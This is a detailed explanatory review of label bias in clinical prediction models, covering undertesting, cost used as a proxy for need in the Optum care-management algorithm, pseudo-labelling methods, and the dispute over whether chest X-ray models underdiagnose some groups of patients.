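If one group has riskier inputs, the effect of undertesting depends on which group doctors test too little. In simulations by Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, the AUROC gap grew as testing of the higher-risk group fell. When they reduced testing in the lower-risk group instead, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when nearly all the ill patients in that group had the wrong label. The higher-risk group contains most of the ill patients, so undertesting it adds many more wrong labels to the data.

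When the signs of disease differ between groups, it also matters which signs doctors use to decide whom to test. If doctors miss only the lowest-risk cases within each group, a model that knows each patient's group can still rank patients correctly. But if they order heart tests based on symptoms typical of men, they will miss some women at high risk, and the model will learn to rank those women too low. In the simulations, the gap widened as the signs doctors relied on differed more from the true signs in the undertested group.

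These results concern only how models rank patients, so a model with no gap could still underestimate the risk in an undertested group.

Real hospitals do test groups at different rates, but much of the difference has other explanations. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) examined emergency visits at two US hospitals, in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and matched Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score (the nurse's rating of urgency). The table gives testing rates at the Boston hospital.

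| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count, before matching | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| Complete blood count, after matching | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel, after matching | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture, after matching | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage), after matching | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Matching removed about four fifths of the difference in blood counts, and Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a troponin test. Results in Michigan were similar. Nurses might give Black and White patients different triage scores for the same problem, which would hide some undertesting. However, the results were similar without matching on the score.

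The remaining differences are small but could affect labels. Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures than matched White patients. If recorded infections fell in the same proportion, about 8% of infections in Black patients would be missing from the data. The study can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't identify which untested patients were ill, and some of the extra tests in White patients may have been unnecessary.

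### When does a model learn the errors?

A model trained on biased labels may not learn the bias. In Jones and Glocker's mislabelling experiments, accuracy fell significantly for the mislabelled group only where its images were easy to distinguish from the other group's. The table gives the AUROC of the models trained to tell the groups apart.

| Characteristic | Retinal photographs | Skin images | Chest X-rays |
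|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Skin tone | – | 0.89 | – |
| Race | – | – | 0.94–0.95 |

Inaccurate labels matter most for ambiguous images. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain sign are ill in both groups, but a quarter of the ill patients in group B are labelled healthy. Among patients with the sign, the records then show disease in 60% of group A and 45% of group B. A model that can identify the group estimates a 45% chance of disease for these patients in B and, with a 50% cut-off, classifies them as healthy. If the model can't identify the group and the groups are equally large, it estimates about 52.5% for everyone with the sign and classifies them all as ill.

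The experiments fit this account, but every combination with an AUROC above 0.9 involved chest X-rays, and no combination below 0.9 did. Something else about the chest X-ray collections could therefore contribute to the difference.

In MIMIC, a set of chest X-rays from Boston, mislabelling women also significantly reduced accuracy for men, whose labels were all correct. Jones and Glocker think the model learned separate rules for women and men and so could no longer use women's X-rays to learn about men, which in effect made the dataset smaller. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they report no such loss for men in CheXpert, where sex was almost as easy to identify.

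A developer might try to prevent the problem by removing group information from the model's internal representation. Jones and Glocker prove that this can't improve performance when the test data have the same distribution as the training data, including the biased labels. It could help only when the test data don't have the bias.

### More data can make the gap worse

Li and colleagues tested what happens when developers respond to a performance gap by collecting more data with the same biased labels. They used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people label next. Three of the five strategies they tried were meant to reduce differences between groups.

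Neither dataset was medical. One came from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women did. Li and colleagues treated income as a biased label for something else, such as what people deserved to earn for their skills. They simulated this true outcome by changing the labels of randomly chosen women until the outcome was equally common in both sexes. Each strategy started with ten labelled people and added one at a time.

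The model seemed to improve with a strategy designed for fairness. It was more accurate for women than for men when measured against recorded income, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. But against the simulated true outcome, it was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. An algorithm that used recorded income to find the worse-served group would have collected more data about men.

The second dataset contained 1,471 Twitter posts, which crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not. For each post, Li and colleagues used the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between posts in African American English and other posts. As the model trained on more of these labels, its accuracy gap between the two groups of posts appeared to shrink, but the gap grew when measured against more careful labels.

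Both tests were deliberately severe. The crowd labels were a worst case, and the random changes to the census labels made women's true outcomes harder for any model to predict, so the exact size of the gaps is a poor guide to what would happen in medicine. But the same problem should occur there, because a model with more data learns the recorded labels better, including their errors. If a hospital collected more X-rays of an underdiagnosed group and the same radiologists diagnosed them, the measured gap could shrink while the model missed more patients who were ill.

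### Relabelling by experts

The most direct remedy is to have several experts independently diagnose each patient again. Suppose each of three radiologists misses 20% of pneumonia cases. A majority vote would miss only 10.4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if all three overlook the same subtle cases. Cross and colleagues suggest recruiting experts with varied backgrounds to reduce shared errors, but they warn that the process is slow and expensive and may not remove the bias completely.

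There is little good evidence that relabelling alone helps. The best result so far in medicine came from the skin disease model that improved after further training on biopsy-confirmed images, but that training provided more examples as well as better labels.

A team with little money should probably relabel some of its test patients first. In the earlier example, 850 of the 1,000 patients in group B are labelled "healthy", but 50 of them are ill. If experts re-examined a random 300 of the 850, they could expect to find about 18 ill patients. A similar check in group A could be expected to find none, and that difference would be enough to show that the labels were biased. Checking only the patients whose label differs from the model's prediction would be cheaper, but it would miss the label errors that the model had learned to repeat.

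Relabelling also works only if the evidence exists. An expert can find an overlooked pneumonia on an old X-ray, but can't reconstruct the result of a blood test that nobody ordered.

### Modelling who gets tested

For untested patients, a developer can estimate the missing outcomes. Training only on tested patients avoids false "healthy" labels, but it discards data and may work badly for people unlike those whom doctors choose to test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a method that uses both groups of patients:

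1. Train a disease model on the tested patients.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of having the test, $\hat{t}$, from the patient's inputs and group.
3. Replace each untested patient's "healthy" label with the disease model's current estimate.
4. Retrain the disease model on everyone, and repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

For each patient, the retraining step minimises

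$$L(q, \hat{Y}) + q\,L(Y, \hat{Y}\hat{t})$$

where $L$ is the loss function, $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted risk, and $q$ is the test result or, for untested patients, the current estimate. The product $\hat{Y}\hat{t}$ is the chance that a patient is both ill and tested, which is the only way to get an "ill" label. For untested patients, the second term lowers the predicted risk, and lowers it more if similar patients usually have the test. Predictions for an undertested group therefore fall less, which offsets some of the bias.

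In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the patients and tested the healthier group twice as often. The new method had a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients had a higher median AUROC, 0.815, but at similar AUROCs the new method usually had a smaller difference between groups.

Chang and Wiens also tried to predict sepsis in 5,301 Black and White patients from an intensive-care database. About 90% of the patients had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true and then hid some of them to simulate biased testing. Their method reached a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the outcomes. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller difference between groups, though one of these ranked patients worse than chance.

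These results are encouraging, but both experiments simulated the testing bias. The method assumes that the inputs contain everything relevant to the disease and that a patient's group has no further effect on the disease. It also learns nothing about patients who have no chance of being tested. The approach is therefore least useful for people whom doctors never test, even though they may have the greatest need for it.

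Outside facts can supply some of the missing information. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) presents a model of breast cancer risk that also accounts for who had a test. Without a constraint on how common the disease is, the model estimated that risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts earlier research. The constraint made the trend more accurate. The model also estimated that Black and Asian women had fewer tests than their risk warranted, but the groups were small and both confidence intervals included zero.

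### Choosing a better outcome

Paulus and Kent recommend replacing a misleading proxy with a label closer to what the developer wants to know. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) did this for knee arthritis in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Black patients report more knee pain than White patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for instance from stress. It could also come from knee damage missed by the grading system, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations.

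A model trained to predict radiologists' grades would repeat any such omission. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported, and used its prediction as a severity score. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's scores accounted for 43%. If Black patients' pain scores were 10 points worse on average, adjusting for the grades would leave a difference of 9.1 points, while adjusting for the network's scores would leave 5.7. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

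This suggests that X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grades omit. It matters for treatment because doctors consider severity when deciding who should have a knee replacement. The diversity of the training data also contributed to the result, so representative sampling was still needed even with a better label.

Pain is also an imperfect label. People may describe the same pain differently, and surgery wouldn't help every painful knee. More than half of the racial difference also remained unexplained. But the researchers had pain reports from everyone in the study, whether or not a doctor had taken their pain seriously. Collecting an outcome from everyone avoids the bias that arises when only some patients get a test or a diagnosis.

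## What happens when the cost of care stands in for the need for care?

When a health system uses predicted costs to decide who gets extra care, patients it has spent less on must be sicker to qualify. This can happen even if the model predicts costs equally well in every group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-documented example, a commercial algorithm, with unusual access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health.

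### Sicker patients with the same score

US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems try to pick the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, the algorithms used to pick patients score about 200 million people a year. The study did not name the product, but according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019), it was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

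The algorithm's inputs come from the previous year's insurance claims and include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label is the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

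Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Judging by earlier studies, the difference in blood sugar control was large enough to imply a 30% difference in mortality.

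To measure the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This widely quoted figure is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. The swaps always replaced a White patient with a Black one, and they were based on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which an algorithm would have to predict. The change was smaller when the researchers trained new models.

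### Why a check of accuracy finds nothing wrong

The bias begins before anyone trains a model. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may have trouble getting transport, time off work or child care, even with insurance. Black patients also trust the health system less on average, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

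The algorithm then learned to predict these costs, and did so well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. With $R$ for the score, $C$ for the cost and $H$ for the number of chronic illnesses, the results were

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}]$$

$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

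A developer who checks only the first line will conclude that the algorithm is fair.

An invented example shows why both lines can hold. Suppose that each chronic illness leads to $3,000 of care a year in group A but only $2,400 in group B. A model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. Patients in A qualify with four illnesses, while patients in B need five. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs per illness, the ratio of illness at any given score is

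$$\frac{H_B}{H_A} = \frac{R / c_B}{R / c_A} = \frac{c_A}{c_B} = 1.25$$

The ratio depends only on spending, so a more accurate model of cost can't improve it.

Counting the Black patients with high scores would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the hospital's sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm scored above the 97th percentile, so it might have seemed to favour them. They were overrepresented because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, but their illnesses warranted an even larger share.

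Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, because the other inputs were enough to predict the difference in spending. Studying how the algorithm reached its scores would not have helped much either. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that standard explanations would probably have shown that cost was important without revealing the unequal access to care that shaped it.

### Three labels compared

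Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores. Its middle columns give these patients' share of all costs and illnesses among the test patients.

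| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing total cost with chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new group accounted for about a quarter less of total costs but 41% more of the chronic conditions. It accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs, so a hospital that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would have given up very little. (Gulamali and colleagues later used the same three outcomes to test AEquity.)

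A count of chronic conditions is also a flawed measure of need, because it weighs mild and severe illnesses equally and includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the count understates their needs too, and the true gap is wider than the study found. The blood tests and blood pressure readings are less affected by this problem, but they exist only for patients who came in for them.

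### Did doctors correct the scores?

Optum's main defence was that the score is only one of many pieces of information. In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company called the researchers' conclusions "misleading" and said the most important element was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

The hospital's enrolment records allow a partial test of this claim. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random from those with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, which the study found was not significantly different. If it had instead chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from those with similar scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

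Doctors at this hospital therefore did little to correct the bias, though some may have had little chance to. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as which practice a patient attended. The study covers one health system, and doctors elsewhere may have relied less on the score.

### Changing the label with the developer

The researchers contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

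This is strong evidence that a developer can remove most of the measured bias without a new kind of algorithm. Some improvement was predictable, though, because the new label included a measure of health and the test also measured health. The result comes from past data, so it doesn't show whether patients received better care. In 2019 the researchers were working with the developer, unpaid, on a better measure of health for a future version.

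On October 25, 2019, within days of the study's publication, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the study had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as Government Technology reported. The researchers agreed that it predicted cost well but objected to using predicted cost to choose patients for extra care.

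### A labelling error or a badly chosen target?

Li and colleagues classify the use of cost as a stand-in for need as a kind of label bias they call a construct gap, in which the label records something other than what the developer wants to predict. They distinguish this from measurement bias, in which the label records the intended thing, but less accurately in one group, as with pulse oximeters.

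Using the cost of care to stand in for need is arguably a labelling error, because it affects a model in the same way as diagnoses that doctors miss more often in one group. The model learns the distortion, and testing it against the same label can't reveal the problem.

This can be called a badly chosen target because the data were recorded correctly, and the fault lies in the developer's decision to use patients' bills as a measure of need. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this "label choice bias" in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health care organisations. They say it was far more common in their work than algorithms that had the right target but predicted it poorly.

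Describing the problem as the wrong choice of target is more useful in practice than describing it as labelling error, because it prompts a team to look for a better outcome to predict, and the hospital already had one in its data. Rechecking the records for labelling errors would waste time here.

### When cost is the right target

Some organisations want to predict cost itself. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a proxy for need from those who want to find expensive patients to reduce spending. An insurer setting aside money for next year's bills needs to know what it will spend, even if it ought to spend more on some patients. If it added $1,801 to each Black patient's forecast to make up for past undertreatment but provided no extra care, its budget would be too high.

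Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable thing to predict for the care programme too, since the programme aimed partly to save money. It was also the usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

An organisation that wants to save money should look for costs it can prevent. Extra nursing may keep someone with heart failure out of hospital, but it won't make a necessary operation cheaper. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management programmes mainly prevent health crises while spending on primary care and help at home goes up, and that they don't reduce costs overall. Avoidable cost is therefore a better target than total cost even for a hospital with purely financial aims, and in the label experiment using it raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%.

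US insurers and government programmes also use risk scores to set payments to health plans, as Rode and Leida noted in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (2020). If a plan is paid what its patients are likely to cost, it receives less for patients who have been undertreated and so has less money to treat them. Even an accurate forecast can therefore prolong undertreatment when it is used to distribute money.

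A care programme should ideally enrol the patients whose health it would improve most, and they may not be the patients with the greatest need. Someone with six well-managed illnesses may gain less from a nurse's attention than someone with three that are out of control. Estimating this benefit means comparing what would happen to each patient with and without the programme, which is much harder than predicting illness.

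### Can a model predict cost without this bias?

Rode and Leida, two actuaries at the consulting firm Milliman, tested two of the firm's own cost-prediction models on Medicare claims. They compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, White patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients averaged 21.5. With the other model, both groups averaged 22.1.

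They suggest that the models avoided the bias partly by not using past costs as an input and making little use of procedure codes. Leaving out past costs might help when patients with the same needs have different access to care. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, but one had trouble getting appointments last year and so cost less. That patient will probably cost less next year as well, so including past cost makes the model better at predicting cost but worse at recognising that the two patients have the same needs.

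*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) supports this argument using the synthetic version of patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. Of the models trained to predict future cost, the simple one gave more priority to patients with high expected needs, while the complex one favored those with high expected spending. When a developer has only a proxy label, leaving out some inputs can therefore make the model fairer and more accurate at finding patients in need.

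Milliman's results are weaker evidence, partly because the firm was testing its own product. The Black patients in its sample cost $978 a month and the White patients $915, although they had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3). The shortfall in spending that caused the bias in the earlier study was apparently absent from this population, at least on average. Even a model that used past costs might therefore have passed the same test. Rode and Leida also acknowledge that their analysis misses undiagnosed illnesses, which could hide a gap.

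### Visits, hospital days and readmissions

Other measures of health care use can mislead in different directions. The table uses the patient averages that Obermeyer and colleagues reported. The last two columns divide each figure by the group's average number of active chronic conditions.

| Yearly use per patient | White | Black | White, per condition | Black, per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
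| Total cost | $7,540 | $8,442 | $6,283 | $4,443 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 | 4.12 | 2.27 |
| Days in hospital | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

These ratios are crude. People without any chronic illness also use some care, so the table probably exaggerates how little care Black patients received for each condition. Still, the rows differ greatly. A model trained to predict outpatient visits would tend to give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. A model trained on days in hospital would score the two groups about equally, and one trained on emergency visits would score Black patients slightly higher. This fits the label experiment, in which the model trained on avoidable cost selected more Black patients than the one trained on total cost.

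Some patients go to the emergency department because they can't see a doctor elsewhere, so more emergency visits don't necessarily mean more illness. Using visits as the label would distort an estimate of how ill people are, but it may be less misleading when deciding whom to offer a care programme, because lack of access to a doctor might be a good reason to offer one.

Readmission within 30 days has a similar weakness. A patient who relapses but can't get back to hospital counts as a success. Another may be treated well but return because nobody could look after them at home. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that judging hospitals by readmission or death rates penalises those that serve poor or non-White patients. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its developers tried out on readmission models, therefore asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate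 proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also warns about inputs that reflect use of care, such as colon cancer screening in a model of stroke risk. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether such models will widen disparities.

Nearly all US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index for triage, the decision about whom to see first. The index combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will need. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues describe testing the index at a large academic medical centre. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the team looked for these in patients' records. The index caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in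 Black patients.

### How to choose a better label

The playbook recommends starting with the decision the model will inform. The team writes down the ideal target, which is what it would want to know when making that decision, and then the actual target, which is the variable the model predicts. The actual target can be hard to find out. In the playbook's example, a manager says an algorithm predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts cost.

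If the two targets differ, the team ranks patients by their scores and plots a measure of the ideal target for each group. Where one group is sicker at the same score, the label is probably biased. Because every measure of health has faults, the playbook advises using several, such as diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. The team can then retrain the model on whichever measures come closest to the ideal target and redraw the plot.

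The people who have tried this method are mostly those who promote it. *Holding algorithmic bias at bay*, from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes an initiative at the school that has helped health systems check their algorithms since November 2019. Obermeyer told Healthcare Innovation, in *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, that changing the label had produced similar results with many other partners.

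Sometimes the data contain no good label, and the team has to collect one. One of the playbook's partner organisations wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had no recent blood sugar test. The organisation trained a model on the patients who had been tested, used it to estimate everyone else's risk, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk. In early results, the model picked out a disproportionate number of patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

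## Which of the three explains underdiagnosis by chest X-ray models?

None of the three biases explains underdiagnosis well on its own. Much of the gap in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients seems to come from differences in their ages and diseases, combined with the use of a single cut-off for everyone. Radiologists may also have missed disease more often in some groups, but the main follow-up studies did not check the radiologists' diagnoses against the X-rays.

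### The 2021 finding

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of neural network on each of three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined.

| Collection | Hospital | Images | Patients | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 | Sex, age, race, insurance |
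| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,648 | 64,740 | Sex, age |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | Sex, age |

An image counts as "no finding" if its record shows none of the listed diseases. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate for this label. With $Y = 1$ for a recorded "no finding" and $\hat{Y} = 1$ for a predicted one, the rate in group $g$ is

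$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 0, G = g)$$

The false positive rate for "no finding" is the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy. The researchers chose this measure because a hospital might use such a model for triage, where an ill patient classified as healthy would wait longer for a doctor. They used one cut-off for all patients.

In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher in female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often higher still in patients who belonged to two of these groups. The model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women, and the highest rates were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the worst results.

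Female and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the difference between the sexes in CheXpert was slight. In the NIH collection, male patients and patients over 80 had the highest rates instead. The NIH test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

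For the size of the racial gaps, the clearest figures come from Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained the same type of network on images from White, Asian and Black patients and set the cut-off so that the model missed 20% of ill patients overall. It missed 23% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients in CheXpert, and 25% and 19% in MIMIC-CXR. (These are shares of images, and some patients had several.)

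### More missed disease, but fewer false alarms

Groups with a high underdiagnosis rate usually had a low overdiagnosis rate, meaning that the model rarely classified their healthy patients as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds.

This argument rules out general inaccuracy, but the same pattern appears whenever a group's scores are shifted relative to a shared cut-off. Glocker and colleagues found almost the same AUROC for "no finding" in Black and White patients (0.88 and 0.87 in CheXpert, and 0.85 for both in MIMIC-CXR). The model ranked patients about equally well within each group, but the cut-off fell at a different point in each group's ranking.

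Their figures for MIMIC-CXR show what this means for 1,000 images from each group:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a recorded disease | 714 | 639 |
| Of these, model wrongly predicts "no finding" | 136 | 160 |
| Images labelled "no finding" | 286 | 361 |
| Of these, model correctly predicts "no finding" | 215 | 289 |
| Share of the model's "no finding" predictions that are wrong | 39% | 36% |

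The model missed disease more often in ill Black patients than in ill White patients, but its "no finding" predictions were slightly more likely to be correct for Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw a similar reversal for sex and age and attributed it to prevalence, since far fewer young patients are ill. They still consider the underdiagnosis rate more important because it describes what happens to people who need treatment.

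### The objection from Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker

Bernhardt and colleagues argued in 2022 that the study could not show where the gaps came from. Part of their objection is that prevalence varies with age. In the CheXpert figures given earlier, "no finding" is much more common in women under 40 than in older women, so a single cut-off should give unequal error rates even if every label is correct.

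Suppose that 8% of older patients and 18% of younger ones have no disease, and that a certain X-ray appearance is four times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones. An older patient with this appearance has odds of 32:92 of being healthy, or a chance of about 26%. For a younger patient, the odds are 72:82, or about 47%. If the model classifies patients as healthy when this chance exceeds 40%, it classifies all the younger patients with this appearance as healthy, including those who are ill, and none of the older ones.

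Their other main argument is that any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random. A model that has learned the bias may then show no gap, while a fair model may show one. Bernhardt and colleagues also saw a contradiction in the study's reasoning. Reading the gaps as underdiagnosis by the model requires assuming that the test labels are mostly correct, but then the training labels are mostly correct too, and the model had no bias to learn.

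The point about fair models is generally right, but it doesn't explain this result. In the earlier example of two groups with 1,000 patients each, the records omit the illnesses of 50 of the 200 ill people in group B. Suppose a fair model detects 80% of ill people and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people in both groups. Measured against the records, it still misses 20% of ill patients in each group, provided the 50 are a random selection. But its apparent false alarm rate is 10% in group A and 14% in group B, because it correctly flags 40 of the 50 unrecorded cases. A fair model would therefore seem to overdiagnose the group whose illnesses doctors miss, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found underdiagnosis.

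A model trained on biased labels can produce the pattern in the 2021 data. In the earlier example of an ambiguous sign, missed diagnoses lowered the recorded share of ill patients among those in group B with the sign from 60% to 45%, so the model called all of them healthy. It would do the same if only 45% of them were really ill. Biased labels and a true difference in prevalence can therefore produce identical results, and the 2021 data can't show which is responsible.

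### Confounding, and the authors' reply

Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. A confounder is a third factor that differs between the groups and also affects the result, as age might. In the MIMIC-CXR images that Glocker and colleagues used, Black patients were 61 years old on average and White patients 66. Women were in 60% of the images of Black patients and 43% of those of White patients, so a comparison by race is partly a comparison by age and sex.

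Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues recognised this problem for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and left them out of their results because insurance type and age were so closely linked. But the same link affects Medicaid patients, who are likely to be younger than average because most older Americans have Medicare.

The original team replied to both critiques. Lee (2022) reported in *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist*, that they agreed with several points, including those about prevalence, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to create the "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the models.

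The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledged that patients might suffer equally whatever the cause, and they did not say that the models were fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued in the 2021 paper that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when prevalence differs, because missing more ill Black patients harms them even if the disease is rarer among Black patients.

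The choice of remedy depends on the cause. If the labels are right, a developer can reweight the training data or adjust the cut-offs for each group. If doctors missed disease more often in one group, Bernhardt and colleagues think new labels may be the only solution. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe drawbacks of separate cut-offs. The hospital must know each patient's group, small groups have too few patients to set a cut-off reliably, and equalising missed disease can cause large differences in false alarms between groups.

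### What happens when the test patients are matched?

Glocker and colleagues tested whether differences in age and disease prevalence between racial groups explain the underdiagnosis. They did not retrain the model, but resampled the test images so that the groups were equal in size and similar in age and prevalence. The table shows the share of ill patients the model missed.

| Disease and test set | White | Asian | Black |
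|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Any disease, CheXpert, matched | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Any disease, MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Any disease, MIMIC-CXR, matched | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert, original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert, matched | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR, original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
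| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR, matched | 15% | 18% | 20% |

For disease in general, matching removed the whole gap between Black and White patients in CheXpert and five points of the six-point gap in MIMIC-CXR. It barely changed the gap for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

Making disease equally common in the groups can't have closed the gap by itself. The underdiagnosis rate counts only ill patients, so at a fixed cut-off it doesn't depend on how many healthy patients the test set includes. The matched groups must have been more alike in some other way, probably in age or in which diseases they had.

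The mix of diseases is a plausible cause because some diseases are easier to miss. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosed patients were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. Among the MIMIC-CXR test images that showed any disease, effusion appeared in about 38% of White patients' images and 26% of Black patients'. Ill Black patients therefore had proportionally fewer of the cases that the model usually catches.

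The result is good evidence that the model had not learned a separate, more lenient rule for predicting "no finding" in Black patients. If it had, the gap should have remained after matching, whether the rule came from real differences in prevalence or from biased labels.

The matching is weaker evidence that the labels are fair, because the researchers matched patients on recorded diagnoses, and a patient whose disease a radiologist missed still counted as healthy. They also did not study Hispanic patients or insurance status, and matching did not change the small gap between the sexes in MIMIC-CXR (21% in women, 19% in men).

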